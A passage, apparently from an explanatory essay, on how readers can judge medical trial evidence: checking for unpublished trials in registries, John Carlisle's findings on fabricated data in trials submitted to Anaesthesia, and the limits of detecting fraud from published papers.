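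*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recommends that auditors of AI-written proofs separate the arguments they reconstructed from the results they took from the literature and from the questions still open. By that standard, the reader has reconstructed the essay's reasoning and found it faulty. They have taken on trust that the review covers every trial and adds up the results correctly, that companies didn't leave unfavourable trials unpublished, and that a 2-point change matters to patients. The reader can partly check for unpublished trials in public registries, where researchers are supposed to list a trial before it starts.

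It is harder for a reader to check whether the trial data are real. In 2021 John Carlisle, an anaesthetist who looks for fabricated research, reported on 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. Where he could see a spreadsheet with each patient's results, he judged that 67 of 153 trials contained false data. Where he had only the manuscript, he judged that 6 of 373 did. The journal had asked some authors for spreadsheets because it already had doubts, so 67 in 153 overstates how common false data are in medicine generally. But the gap between the two figures shows how little of the false data a reader could detect from a published paper.

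Agreement between teams that don't know each other is some evidence against fabrication, since one fabricator can't produce twelve independent trials. To check further, someone has to look at hospital records, as Brian Deer did for the children in the *Lancet* study, and the reader has to trust that person.
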